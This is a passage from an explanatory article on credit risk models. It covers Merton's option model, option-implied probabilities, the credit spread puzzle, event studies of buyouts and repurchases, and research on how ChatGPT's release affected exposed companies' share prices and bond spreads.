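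**The calculation assumes no interest and no risk premium.** The two-outcome example in *The Merton model* shows how both affect the answer. A business costs 100 today, will be worth 110 or 85 in a year, and must repay 100 then. The true chance of the bad outcome is 10%, but the price of the business and an interest rate of 5% imply a risk-neutral chance of 20%. The shares will pay 10 or nothing, and cost 7.62.

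An investor can recover the 10 from today's price by adding a year's interest to 7.62, which gives 8, and dividing by the risk-neutral chance of survival, 80%. Dividing by the true chance of survival, 90%, would give only 8.9. To use the true chance, the investor would also have to know that shareholders in this example require a return of about 18%. A default probability taken from bond or CDS prices is risk-neutral, so it suits this calculation better than a historical default rate. But if the shares could have more than one value when the company survives, the calculation gives a risk-neutral average of those values, which may differ from the figure a forecaster would expect.

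### What option prices add

If a company's shares are a call option on its business, the whole business can count as a call too. Capital Gains describes this call as having a strike price (the fixed price at which the option's owner may buy) of zero. The two market prices of the company with $10 billion of debt therefore give the values of calls at only two strikes. The call with a strike of zero is worth $100 billion, and the call with a strike of $10 billion, which is the shares, is worth $99 billion.

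Traded options on a company's shares can provide many more strikes. Breeden and Litzenberger (1978), in *Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices*, showed how to use option prices to calculate the price of a dollar paid only if the share price ends up between two chosen levels, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Suppose a share costs $15, interest is zero and the share can end the year only at $0, $10, $20, $30 or $40. One-year calls have these prices:

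| Strike | Price of call | Drop in price to next strike | Chance share ends above this strike | Chance share ends at this strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15.00 | $7.00 | 70% | 30% |
| $10 | $8.00 | $4.50 | 45% | 25% |
| $20 | $3.50 | $2.50 | 25% | 20% |
| $30 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10% | 15% |
| $40 | $0.00 | – | 0% | 10% |

An investor who buys the call at $10 and sells the one at $20 pays $4.50. The pair returns $10 if the share ends at $20 or more and nothing otherwise, so the chance that the share ends at $20 or more is 45%. The same method gives a 25% chance of $30 or more. The difference, 20%, is the chance that the share ends at exactly $20. An investor could bet on that outcome with a butterfly spread, which means buying one call at $10, selling two at $20 and buying one at $30. The spread costs $8 − $7 + $1, or $2, and pays $10 only if the share ends at $20.

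With strikes very close together, the chance of ending above a strike depends on the slope of the curve of call prices, and the probability density depends on its curvature. If C(K) is the price of a call with strike K,

- chance of ending above K = −e^(rT) × dC/dK;
- probability density at K = e^(rT) × d²C/dK².

Probabilities taken from option prices are risk-neutral, like those taken from bonds, but they can help distinguish between some futures that are consistent with the same bond and share prices. Suppose a company with $10 billion of debt has a billion shares at $99 each. A call option with a strike price of $990 is worthless if the good outcome is a 10% chance of a $1,000 billion business, but worth $49.50 if it is a 5% chance of a $1,990 billion business. Options on the shares can't be used to work out what lenders would recover in a default, because the shares would be worth zero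 whatever the lenders recovered.

Real strikes also have gaps between them. Reasonable Deviations' *Option-implied probability distributions, part 2* (2020) warns against filling these by drawing straight lines between the known prices. A straight line would price the $105 call at exactly the average of the $100 and $110 calls, so a butterfly spread using the three would cost nothing. Either the share would have no chance of ending between $100 and $110, or traders could get a chance of profit for free.

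In reply to the argument about OpenAI, another participant in the forum discussion tried the method on Nvidia, whose shares then cost about $124. Calls expiring in December 2026 cost $15 at a strike of $275 and $14.50 at $280. Dividing the 50-cent difference by the $5 between the strikes gave an estimate of roughly a 10% chance that the shares would end above $280. The participant recognised that this estimate is fragile because few people trade such options. An error of 25 cents in one of the prices could have changed it to 5% or 15%.

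The highest available strike was $280, a little more than double the share price. Above that level, option prices again could not distinguish a good few years for Nvidia from a small chance of something extraordinary. A call worth $14.50 with a 10% chance of paying anything must pay $145 on average when it does pay. That average is the same whether the shares are worth about $425 in all those cases, or end just above $280 nine times out of ten and are worth about $1,730 the tenth time.

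The options' maturities are short too. These Nvidia options ran for about two and a half years. Hull and his co-authors chose options with about two months to run because they needed ones that traded reasonably often, while roughly 85% of the CDS quotes in their data were for five years. They used Merton's model to connect the two. In that model, a falling share price leaves a company with more debt relative to its value, which makes the shares more volatile. Options with low strikes therefore imply higher volatilities than options with high strikes, and the difference depends on how much debt the company has. Two option prices are enough to work out both its relative debt and its asset volatility, without estimating its debts from its accounts. But this method again assumes a lognormal distribution, and *Implied Probabilities and Volatility in Credit Risk* (2025) adds that volatilities taken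 from option prices may contain noise.

### Why a company might not sell shares to rescue its bonds

All these calculations assume that a company's shares can sensibly be worth $99 billion while its bonds trade at 10 cents on the dollar. The obvious objection is that such a company could sell $10 billion of new shares and repay its lenders in full, so its bonds ought to be safe.

The problem is that the existing shareholders would pay for the rescue, so they have no reason to agree to it before they must. After the sale and the repayment, the business is still worth $100 billion and has no debts. The new shareholders own $10 billion of it, which leaves the old ones with $90 billion, down from $99 billion. The $9 billion they lost has gone to the lenders, whose claim has risen in value from $1 billion to $10 billion.

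When a company's debt is risky, part of the benefit of any new money goes to its existing lenders, so shareholders may refuse to supply money even for a good investment. Economists call this problem *debt overhang*. Wu and Xu set out how, in Merton's model, bondholders receive a fraction 1 − N(d₁) of any small rise in asset value. For the company in Hull's textbook example, that is about 9 cents of each dollar. A $1 million project funded by shareholders would have to add almost $1.1 million to asset value before they gained anything.

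How the company spends the money also matters. Suppose the company with a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 billion sells $10 billion of shares and spends the money on more of the same business. It still has a 10% chance of success, but success would now make it worth $1,100 billion. The total value of its shares rises by the full $10 billion, and its bonds stay at 10 cents. Such a company may raise large sums from shareholders without making its lenders any safer.

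The company might try to buy back its bonds at 10 cents instead. But each lender would do better to wait, because the last few bonds would be safe once the company had bought the others. If lenders expected it to buy all the bonds, the price would rise towards face value before it had bought many.

The objection is much stronger for debt that must be repaid soon. If the $10 billion fell due tomorrow, while the shares were worth $99 billion, shareholders would rather give up $9 billion than lose everything in a default. The company would sell shares and repay, so bonds due tomorrow should trade near face value. The low bond price makes sense only if investors expect to learn the company's fate before it has to repay. By then the company will either be worth $1,000 billion and not need rescuing, or be worth nothing and be unable to sell shares. A high share value therefore protects payments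 due next month better than payments due in five years.

A company's chance to protect itself by selling shares can also disappear faster than the company can use it. Lehman Brothers started trying to sell shares while investors still thought it would probably survive, but it ran out of time. On 9 June 2008 it announced a $2.8 billion loss and a plan to raise $6 billion by selling stock, and its shares fell by more than 9% that afternoon. According to Brigo and colleagues, a year's insurance against Lehman's default cost 397 basis points that month, which implied only about a 6% chance of default. In late August Lehman's executives were still looking for capital around the world. Its shares fell by 45% on 9 September, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a week later.

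Lenders to much healthier companies also seem to allow for sudden failure. Hurd and Zhou note that even companies with good credit ratings pay a credit spread on very short debts. If asset value could only move smoothly, and everyone knew how far it was from the default point, these companies would have almost no chance of defaulting within a few weeks, and the spread would be almost zero. Sudden falls in asset value would explain the spread. So would doubts about a company's accounts, which Brigo and colleagues emphasise, because investors may not learn how close the company is to default until it is too late to sell their shares. Trading costs, or disagreement between shareholders and lenders, can also keep bond prices low while shares are expensive.

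## Statistical comparisons of bond yields with share prices and volatility

In the late 1990s American share prices rose strongly, while corporate bonds did poorly because their credit spreads were widening. Shareholders seemed optimistic about the economy, while lenders seemed worried. Greater volatility could explain both, because in the option model it raises the value of shares and lowers the value of bonds. Economists have tested this idea by comparing the yields on thousands of bonds with the behaviour of the issuers' shares.

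### Volatility and spreads in the late 1990s

Campbell and Taksler (2003), in *Equity Volatility and Corporate Bond Yields*, gave five possible reasons for shares and corporate bonds to diverge:

- Investors expect higher profits, which helps shares much more than bonds.
- The companies that issue most of the bonds are not the ones that dominate share indexes.
- Investors will pay more for the ease of trading government bonds, which lowers corporate bond prices but need not affect shares.
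- Newly issued bonds have different terms, such as a more valuable right for the company to repay early.
- Companies become more volatile, which, for given expected profits, helps shareholders and hurts lenders.

Optimism about profits can't be the whole explanation, because it should have narrowed spreads. To examine the other explanations, Campbell and Taksler used records of bond trades between 1995 and 1999 by American insurers, which held about a third of the country's corporate bonds. They kept only fixed-rate bonds rated from AA to BBB, and dropped any with early repayment rights or other special features. The average spread on these bonds was 101 basis points in 1995, 75 in 1996, 78 in 1997, 127 in 1998 and 133 in 1999. Spreads also widened within each rating, rising between 1997 and 1999 from 58 to 85 basis points for AA bonds and from 98 to 175 for BBB bonds, so a shift towards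 lower-rated issuers cannot explain the change.

They then matched 21,568 of the trades, in the bonds of 581 issuers, with share prices and company accounts. For each trade they measured how much the company's shares had fluctuated, relative to the market, over the previous 180 days. The table shows how much of the variation in spreads their equations explained. Every equation also included control variables, such as government bond yields and the bond's maturity and coupon.

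| Information added to the control variables | Variation in spreads explained |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Company accounts | 28% |
| Credit ratings | 34% |
| Share volatility, share returns and company size | 36% |
| Credit ratings and the share data | 41% |

Campbell and Taksler conclude that equity volatility and credit ratings each explain about a third of the variation in bond spreads. That third includes what the control variables explain by themselves, to which the share data added about 10 percentage points and the ratings between 8 and 9. Half a year of share prices was still at least as informative about a bond's spread as its credit rating.

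The response to volatility was also large. When a company's yearly equity volatility was one percentage point higher, its spread was about 14 basis points wider, or 16 on a slightly different measure of volatility. Campbell and Taksler compared the 16-point response with the prediction from Merton's model. That prediction depends on how much of the shares' volatility comes from the business itself. It was 1.6 basis points if the company's debt was treated as riskless, and 3.5 if the debt was treated as equally volatile to the shares. Neither assumption is realistic, but even the higher prediction is less than a quarter of the actual response.

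Some of this gap reflects months in which volatility and spreads rose at many companies together. Comparing each company only with itself over time, Campbell and Taksler found a response of about 13 basis points. It fell to about 6 when they also removed the movements common to all bonds in each month. That is still more than Merton's model predicts, but by a much smaller margin. In *Explaining CDS prices with Merton's model before and after the Lehman default*, Gemmill and Marra (2019) report that later studies have mostly found smaller effects, and suspect that Campbell and Taksler's estimates were larger because of the insurers' trade prices they used.

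Five years is a short period, so Campbell and Taksler also looked at average yields on A-rated bonds from 1963 to 1999. The yield spread in Standard & Poor's index had a correlation of about 0.7 with the volatility specific to individual companies, but only about 0.1 with the volatility of the share market. This fits the option model, in which lenders care about all of a company's risk, including the part that shareholders can diversify away. An equation fitted to data up to 1994 predicted spreads for 1995 to 1999 with a typical error of 34 basis points if it included volatility and 67 if it did not.

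The evidence from the longer period is weaker than these figures suggest. Both the spread and company-specific volatility trended upwards, and two rising series can be correlated without any link between them. The results also depend on the choice of index. Adding volatility raised the explained variation from 37% to 66% with Standard & Poor's index, but only from 9% to 14% with Moody's.

### What the correlation cannot show

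A correlation between equity volatility and spreads does not prove that companies' businesses had become riskier. Take the earlier company that owes 100 in five years, with interest at zero and asset volatility at 20%. If its business falls in value from 200 to 150, Merton's model gives these results:

| Asset value | Asset volatility | Equity value | Equity volatility | Credit spread, basis points |
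|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 101.6 | 38% | 33 |
| 150 | 20% | 55.4 | 47% | 110 |

When a company loses value, its debt grows relative to its assets. Its equity volatility and credit spread then both rise, even if the business is no more volatile than before. Campbell and Taksler included measures of debt in some of their equations, but most of these came from the previous year's accounts. A general loss of confidence could also raise both volatility and spreads, by making investors demand a larger premium for risk.

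The study also tests only half of the original puzzle, because it relates volatility to bond yields but does not measure whether volatility raised share prices. In the same equations, companies whose shares had done well tended to have narrower spreads. Beating the market by about 12% over the half-year went with a spread about 3 basis points lower. Good news for shareholders was therefore usually good news for lenders, even if some value also passed from lenders to shareholders.

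The 21,568 trades provide less evidence than the same number of independent trades would, since many involve the same issuers in the same months. Campbell and Taksler's main test treats every trade as independent and estimates the effect of volatility at 39 times its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A more cautious method estimates the effect separately for each month and puts it at 13 times its standard error. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result, but neither can establish a cause.

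### The credit spread puzzle

Merton's model also tends to predict spreads that are too low on average. For Campbell and Taksler's issuers, the version that treats debt as riskless when estimating asset volatility predicted an average spread of 39 basis points, and the version that treats debt as very risky predicted 168. The actual average was 141. The predicted spread therefore depends heavily on asset volatility, which nobody can observe directly.

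Economists have tried to settle the matter by requiring the models to match the historical record of defaults. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the model's inputs so that companies with a given rating default as often as such companies have in the past, with typical recovery rates.
2. Add a premium for risk, based on what investors have earned on shares. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the extra yearly return per unit of volatility.
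3. Calculate the spread that the model predicts and compare it with the market's.

In Merton's model the second step has a simple form. If p is the actual chance of default within T years and θ is the Sharpe ratio of the company's assets, then

risk-neutral default probability = N(N⁻¹(p) + θ√T),

where N⁻¹ reverses N, turning a probability back into a point on the bell curve. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of defaulting within five years and lenders would recover 40%. If investors wanted no premium for risk, its spread would be about 12 basis points. A Sharpe ratio of 0.22, a common estimate for American companies, raises the default probability from 1% to 3.3% and the spread to about 40 basis points.

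Huang and Huang (2012), in *How Much of the Corporate-Treasury Yield Spread Is Due to Credit Risk?*, ran this kind of test on a wide range of structural models. The models differed but produced similar spreads once they matched the same default history. Credit risk accounted for only a small fraction of the spread on investment-grade bonds (those rated BBB or higher), and an even smaller fraction at short maturities. It accounted for much more of the spread on high-yield bonds, which have lower ratings. The shortfall on investment-grade bonds became known as the *credit spread puzzle*. Some premium above expected losses is normal, since spreads have been roughly twice default losses over the long run, according to *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, but the premium on safe companies' bonds looks too large for the risk in the models.

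Feldhütter and Schaefer (2018) disagreed in *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle*. Investment-grade companies default so rarely that the historical rate for a single rating and maturity is a poor guide to the true probability. Feldhütter and Schaefer therefore used default rates for many ratings and maturities together to estimate a single default point, the company value, as a proportion of debt, at which a company defaults. They used this estimate in the Black–Cox model, which allows a company to default before its debt falls due. The model matched average investment-grade spreads well but predicted spreads that were too low for high-yield bonds, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of trading those bonds.

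Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2020), in *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?*, replied that this result depended on counting debt at its book value, the amount in the company's accounts. This matters most for companies close to failure. If a company's shares are worth 5 and its debt of 100 trades at 40, its assets are worth 45, but counting the debt at book value gives 105. The company then appears to default while its assets still exceed its debts. Matching such defaults requires a high default point in the model, which also raises the predicted spreads for healthy companies. With debt at market value, Bai and colleagues found a puzzle for investment-grade bonds but not for high-yield ones, the reverse of Feldhütter and Schaefer's result. They argued that investors must also demand a large premium for the risk of sudden jumps in asset value.

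Huang, Nozawa and Shi (2025), in *The Global Credit Spread Puzzle*, examined the dispute in eight countries, using data mostly from 1997 to 2017. They measured spreads over swap rates, which are fixed interest rates that banks quote to one another, because researchers had used them in the recent debate. This choice alone reduces the spread to be explained, since American A-rated bonds yielded on average 99 basis points more than government bonds but only 59 more than swap rates.

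The method of setting the default point also made a large difference to the predicted spreads. For American BBB bonds, whose spread averaged 127 basis points, the Black–Cox model's prediction was 33 basis points too low with Feldhütter and Schaefer's method and 67 too low with Bai and colleagues' method. Even with Feldhütter and Schaefer's method, which favours the model, predictions were significantly too low in 17 of 24 combinations of country and investment-grade rating.

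Huang and colleagues then added to the model the cost of finding a buyer for a bond that trades rarely. They estimated this cost from the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices rather than from credit spreads, so adding it did not guarantee a better fit. The table gives the new model's results for BBB bonds, in basis points. A minus sign means the predicted spread was too low.

| Country | Average spread over swap rates | Error with default risk only | Error with trading costs added |
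|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 183 | −151 | −10 |
| United Kingdom | 140 | −92 | −26 |
| Canada | 139 | −105 | −22 |
| United States | 127 | −33 | +25 |
| Italy | 122 | −15 | +30 |
| France | 100 | +18 | +76 |
| Germany | 87 | −11 | +42 |
| Japan | 26 | +34 | +54 |

Adding trading costs to the model closes most of the gap between predicted and actual spreads in Australia, Britain and Canada, but makes the predictions too high in the other five countries. Across all 24 combinations, the number with significantly low predictions falls from 17 to 6. The model also explains more of the variation in individual investment-grade spreads, between 34% and 79% depending on the country, compared with between 19% and 35% before. This improvement suggests that trading costs help explain spreads. The average errors alone would be weak evidence, because any extra cost raises every predicted spread.

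Features of the corporate bond market probably do not explain all of the credit spread puzzle. Culp, Nozawa and Veronesi (2014), in *Option-Based Credit Spreads*, built "pseudo bonds" by combining US government bonds with the sale of traded put options. These pay off like corporate bonds but are not traded in the corporate bond market, yet they also show the puzzle. Cremers, Driessen and Maenhout, in *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads*, used the prices of options on shares and share indexes to estimate how much investors pay for protection against sudden falls. Including that premium brought their model's spreads much closer to actual spreads.

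A safe company's bond spread is a particularly poor measure of its chance of default, because a spread of 100 basis points may consist mostly of trading costs and a premium for risk.

### Monthly changes and hedge ratios

A model can predict the average spread poorly but still correctly predict how spreads respond to news. *The Determinants of Credit Spread Changes* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Martin, 2001) therefore studied monthly changes in the spreads of American industrial companies' bonds. The variables that should matter according to structural models, such as a company's debt ratio and volatility, explained less than a quarter of the variation.

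The unexplained changes in spreads moved closely together across bonds, which random errors in individual bond prices would not have done. A single common factor accounted for most of these changes. Collin-Dufresne and his co-authors tried several economic and financial variables but could not identify the factor. They concluded that monthly changes in spreads came mainly from supply and demand within the corporate bond market, unrelated to credit risk or to the usual measures of how easily bonds trade. One month's widening in a company's spread may therefore reveal very little about that company, especially if other companies' spreads widened too.

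Schaefer and Strebulaev (2008), in *Structural Models of Credit Risk Are Useful*, asked a narrower question: when a company's shares rise by 1%, how much do its bonds rise? Traders call the answer a hedge ratio, because it tells them how many shares to sell short to protect a holding of bonds. In Merton's model it is

percentage change in bonds for a 1% change in shares = (1/N(d₁) − 1) × equity value ÷ value of debt.

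If a company is worth 200 and owes 100 in five years, a 1% rise in its shares should raise the value of its bonds by about 0.04% at an asset volatility of 20%, 0.17% at 40% and 0.26% at 60%. Bond prices should therefore barely respond to share prices when a company is safe, and should follow them more closely as it becomes riskier.

Schaefer and Strebulaev found that bond returns were consistent with the hedge ratios from even this simple model. This is compatible with the result of Collin-Dufresne and his colleagues, because bonds can respond to shares by the right amount on average even when other influences cause most of their monthly movement. Schaefer and Strebulaev inferred that the models' spreads were too low probably more because of influences other than credit risk than because the models described default risk badly. Their test supports using a share price to estimate how a bond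 should respond to company news more than it supports using the model to decide whether the bond is cheap.

### Turning credit spreads into volatility

Instead of asking what spread a given volatility should produce, one can ask what volatility would justify the actual spread. Kelly, Manzo and Palhares (2025), in *Credit-Implied Volatility*, do this with CDS premiums. Their method is as follows:

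1. Take the CDS premium on a company at a given maturity and treat it as the credit spread.
2. Estimate the company's debt ratio, which is its book debt divided by the sum of that debt and its equity value.
3. Put the debt ratio, the maturity and the risk-free rate into Merton's formula for the spread.
4. Find the asset volatility that makes the formula give the actual premium.

Suppose interest rates are zero. One company has a debt ratio of 20%, and five-year protection against its default costs 54 basis points. Another has a debt ratio of 80%, and the same protection costs 206 basis points. The second company's protection costs almost four times as much, but its implied asset volatility is only 20%, compared with 40% for the first. If the first company's asset volatility were also 20%, its premium would be less than a tenth of a basis point.

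The same pattern appears in market prices. A draft of the study (Kelly, Manzo and Palhares, 2016) covers 530 companies between 2002 and 2014. Companies with little debt have low CDS premiums, but not nearly as low as Merton's model predicts, so their implied volatilities are high. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much higher implied volatility is for companies with a debt ratio of 10% than for those with more debt. The adjusted figures allow for differences in size, industry, credit rating and the measured riskiness of the business.

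| CDS maturity | 10% compared with 90% debt | The same, adjusted | 10% compared with 50% debt, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 | 26 | 22 |
| 5 years | 33 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 years | 22 | 8 | 8 |

More than half of the original difference disappears after the adjustment, partly because companies with riskier businesses tend to borrow less. Nearly all of the remaining difference is between companies with low debt and those with medium debt, and it is largest for one-year protection.

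Kelly and colleagues attribute the remainder to fear of extreme losses. A company with a debt ratio of 10% defaults only if its business loses about nine-tenths of its value. Merton's model assumes a lognormal distribution, which makes such a loss almost impossible within a year unless volatility is enormous. Buyers still pay for protection against default, as though such losses were more likely than the model implies. Share options provide little information about losses this severe, because even those with the lowest strikes pay out long before a low-debt company would default.

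To see what kind of risk would fit, they built models in which all companies are exposed to the same shocks. A model with changing volatility but no jumps explained only 11% of the variation in CDS premiums. One with sudden jumps in asset value explained 70%, and a model with both explained 78%. In the combined model, an economy-wide jump occurs about once every 116 years and typically cuts asset values roughly in half. Some jumps are far worse, and only those could bankrupt a company with little debt.

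These are risk-neutral figures, so they combine the chance of a disaster with the premium that investors pay to avoid one. The draft also reports that sellers of protection earned the highest risk-adjusted returns on short contracts and on companies with little debt. This could mean that buyers overpaid, or that no disaster happened during the sample period. If disasters came every 116 years on average, a 13-year sample would have about a 90% chance of missing one.

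The method is also sensitive to small costs. Five-year protection on a company with a debt ratio of 20% and a true asset volatility of 25% should cost about 1 basis point. If dealers added 10 basis points to cover their expenses, the company's implied volatility would rise to about 31%. The same addition would raise the implied volatility of the company with a debt ratio of 80% by only about half a percentage point. Some of what looks like fear of disaster could therefore be a minimum charge for selling protection. Kelly and colleagues find the same pattern in corporate bonds, but bonds also have trading costs. The puzzle in pseudo bonds is better evidence that investors pay extra for protection against severe losses.

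Gemmill and Marra independently found the pattern in five-year CDS premiums on 40 investment-grade American companies. In March 2005, a curve based on debt ratios alone explained 91% of the differences in implied volatility. Investors seemed to be pricing one shared risk of catastrophe, largely regardless of the company. By March 2009, after Lehman Brothers failed, the curve explained only 21%.

Their data also contain a later case of calm share prices alongside wide credit spreads:

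| Period | Average equity volatility | Average CDS premium, basis points | Average debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to early September 2008 | 23% | 40 | 13% |
| Mid-September 2008 to December 2009 | 40% | 124 | 21% |
| 2010 to 2012 | 24% | 93 | 18% |

Equity volatility returned almost to its old level, but CDS premiums stayed at more than twice theirs. Somewhat higher debts may explain part of the difference. Gemmill and Marra's model, which allows for debt and volatility, still predicted lower premiums than investors were paying. The size of this gap, which was large for some companies and negligible for others, was related to their credit ratings, uncertainty about their earnings and how easily their CDS traded.

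## Studies of events that moved shares and bonds in opposite directions

When equity volatility and credit spreads rise together over several years, many changes could be responsible. Fewer could explain a price move that immediately follows a dated event. If a company announces on a Tuesday that it will borrow heavily to buy back its own shares, and by Wednesday its shares have risen and its bonds have fallen, slow changes in the economy can't explain the move. Researchers call a comparison of prices just before and just after news an *event study*.

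### Measuring the reaction

The researcher estimates what a security would have returned without the news, usually from the returns of similar securities over the same days. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this estimate. If a company's bonds lose 0.8% over three days in which bonds of similar rating and maturity lose 0.5%, their abnormal return is −0.3%. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies that made announcements on different dates cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news.

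Companies choose when to act, however. Managers who buy back shares may know profits are about to improve, so their announcement is good news about the business as well as a plan to pay out cash. Investors may also have expected the event. If they already gave a takeover a 60% chance, prices on the day of the announcement will show only 40% of its effect. Measuring price changes over a longer period includes the effect of earlier leaks, but also the effect of more unrelated news.

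Bond returns are also hard to measure because many bonds don't trade every day, so the latest price may be older than the news. The choice of benchmark matters too. *Measuring Abnormal Bond Performance* (Bessembinder, Kahle and colleagues, 2005) found that common ways of calculating monthly abnormal returns on bonds produce biased tests.

When a company's shares rise and its bonds fall, most of the shareholders' gain may still have come from somewhere other than the bondholders. If shares worth $8 billion rise by 2%, shareholders gain $160 million. If the same company's bonds, worth $2 billion, fall by 1%, bondholders lose $20 million. At most an eighth of the shareholders' gain came from the bondholders, and the rest must be new value or have come from someone else, such as the tax authorities.

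### Buyouts and spin-offs

In a leveraged buyout, investors buy all of a company's shares, mostly with borrowed money that the company itself must repay. Take the earlier company worth 200, which owes 100 in five years, with asset volatility at 20% and interest at zero. To help pay for the buyout, it issues new debt with a face value of 70, due on the same date, to lenders who pay a fair price. The new owners may also run the business better and raise its value to 220. Merton's model gives these results:

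| Terms of the deal | Value of business | Value of old bonds | Left for old shareholders and buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buyout | 200 | 98.4 | 101.6 |
| New debt ranks equally with old | 200 | 88.3 | 111.7 |
| New debt ranks equally with old | 220 | 91.2 | 128.8 |
| New debt ranks behind old | 220 | 99.0 | 121.0 |
| Old lenders can demand face value | 220 | 100.0 | 120.0 |

If the new debt ranks equally with the old and the business doesn't improve, the buyout only moves about 10 from the old lenders to the shareholders and buyers. If the business becomes worth 20 more, the shareholders and buyers gain 27, of which 7 comes from the old lenders. Share prices alone would not be enough to tell how much of the gain came from the lenders and how much from the improvement in the business.

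Covenants can turn a lender's loss in a buyout into a gain. If the contract requires new debt to be repaid after the old, the old lenders share a little in the company's improvement. If it gives lenders a right to repayment at face value when the company changes hands, they can exchange a slightly risky bond for cash. An average bond return near zero across many buyouts could therefore hide large losses on unprotected bonds and gains on protected ones. Comparing the two groups is a better test of whether wealth moved from lenders to shareholders than the average return, especially when the same company issued both kinds of bond, because the same news about the business then affects both.

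A spin-off turns a division into a separate company and gives its shares to the existing shareholders. It can hurt lenders even without new borrowing. Suppose a company owes 100 and has two divisions, each equally likely to end up worth 40 or 160, independently of the other. While they stay together, lenders lose only if both divisions do badly, so the debt is worth 95. If the divisions separate and take half the debt each, the debt is worth 90, because a division that does well no longer covers the other's shortfall. If one division keeps all the debt, the debt is worth 70 and shareholders gain the 25 that lenders lose. A covenant that made both companies guarantee the whole debt would keep its value at 95. A real spin-off might also improve the management of both businesses, so any test here too has to include the combined value of shares and bonds.

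### Share repurchases

A share repurchase can hurt lenders in the same way as a dividend, but it can also signal that managers think the shares are cheap. *The Wealth Effects of Repurchases on Bondholders* (Maxwell and Stephens, 2003) examined abnormal returns on shares, bonds and the two combined, and found evidence of both effects. Bondholders lost more when the repurchase was larger and when the debt was riskier. Bond ratings were twice as likely to go down as up after the announcement. The larger losses from larger repurchases are good evidence of a transfer from bondholders to shareholders, since a larger repurchase should, if anything, be a stronger signal of good news.

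A later study, *Bond market reaction to stock repurchases* (2011), reached a different conclusion using daily data on open-market repurchases from 1994 to 2002. Bond yields fell significantly around the announcements, so lenders gained. There was no sign of a transfer from lenders to shareholders, even at the companies where it seemed most likely. If these results are right, investors usually cared more about the good news than about the lost cash, and both shares and bonds gained.

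Part of the disagreement may come from the benchmarks. According to *Asset Volatility and Wealth Transfers*, comparing a company's bonds with others of the same rating biases their abnormal returns upwards, particularly for small bonds that rarely trade. This bias could hide a modest loss. The average effect of repurchases on lenders is unsettled, and the case that they transfer wealth from lenders to shareholders is strongest when the repurchase is large and the debt is already risky.

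### ChatGPT and the value of exposed companies

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Almost no company had any influence over that date, which removes one of the main problems with studying repurchases. But the news reached every company at once, so researchers have to compare companies that the technology might affect a lot with those it might affect less.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, built a measure of this exposure from the work that each company's employees do:

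1. They took descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each task more effectively.
2. They averaged the results for the tasks in each occupation. White-collar occupations scored 40% on average, and blue-collar and service occupations 9%.
3. They averaged the occupations in each company according to its mix of staff, which they took from online professional profiles.

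In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. A company one standard deviation more exposed than another gained about 1.7% more. The result held within industries and when the technology sector was excluded. Analysts also raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings more for exposed companies, and those companies' profitability later rose relative to others'. In a talk in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Schubert showed that exposed companies' shares rose again when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He said investors would eventually anticipate such gains.

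### The same companies' bonds

Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, applied the same measure to credit spreads. Their panel covers 10,245 bonds of 800 American companies outside finance, with 308,248 monthly observations from 2021 to 2024. They fixed each company's exposure at its level before the release, so that later changes in its staff could not affect the comparison. The average exposure was 34%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Their main equation is

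spread = β × (exposure, if the month is in 2023 or 2024) + bond effect + month effect + controls.

The bond effect removes permanent differences between bonds, and the month effect removes anything that moved all spreads equally in a given month. The controls include the company's debt, profits and share return. After these adjustments, β is how much more the spreads of exposed companies rose after the release, or how much less they fell. The next table gives β per standard deviation of exposure.

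| Comparison | Effect, basis points |
|---|---|
| Bond effects only | 7.9 |
| Bond and month effects | 6.2 |
| The same, without November 2022 to January 2023 | 6.6 |
| One average spread per company each month | 10.9 |
| The same, within industries | 7.2 |
| Only bonds that the company can't repay early | 20.3 |
| One-year CDS premiums | 7.4 |
| Three-year CDS premiums | 8.9 |

Gandhi and colleagues' headline figure of nearly 8 basis points comes from the version without month effects. Because the average spread fell from 162 basis points to 135 over the period, the 6.2 estimate is safer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. The CDS results suggest that investors saw more risk of default and were not just finding these bonds harder to trade, though the effects on five-year and longer contracts were not statistically significant.

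Shares in the exposed companies did better over the same two years, with monthly returns 0.55 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. This evidence differs from the two-week jump after the release, because investors who had priced in the whole opportunity at once would have had no reason to keep pushing the shares up. The later gains must reflect further news, about AI or something else.

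Gandhi and colleagues ran two tests to check for a false result. In the placebo test, they pretended the release had happened a year earlier. They report an effect close to zero, without giving the figure. In the randomisation test, they shuffled the exposure scores among companies 1,000 times and re-estimated the effect each time. The shuffled estimates had a standard deviation of 1.75 basis points, and none was as large as the real one.

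Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but shuffling can't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Anything else that hurt the lenders of companies with many office workers from late 2022 would pass the same test. Comparing companies within the same industry and month deals with some of these alternatives, such as a general slump in technology.

The timing gives more reason for doubt. The monthly estimates are mostly close to zero before the release and reach 3.4 basis points in November 2022. ChatGPT was released on the last day of that month, and each monthly spread is an average over the month's trades. Nearly all of November's trades happened before the public could use ChatGPT, so at least part of the widening seems to have started without it.

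Later releases provide only limited support. Across ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three other models, the average effect was between 1.1 and 2.4 basis points. The study compares the three months before each release with the three months after, so the period after ChatGPT overlaps the period before GPT-4.

Comparing the most and least exposed companies directly suggests a larger effect. By the end of 2024, the most exposed fifth had spreads 13.6 basis points above their average before the release, while the least exposed fifth had spreads 27.1 below theirs, a gap of about 41. At 6.2 basis points per standard deviation, exposure would explain the whole gap only if the two groups differed by more than six standard deviations. Other differences between them probably account for much of it.

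### Whether a new option explains the divergence

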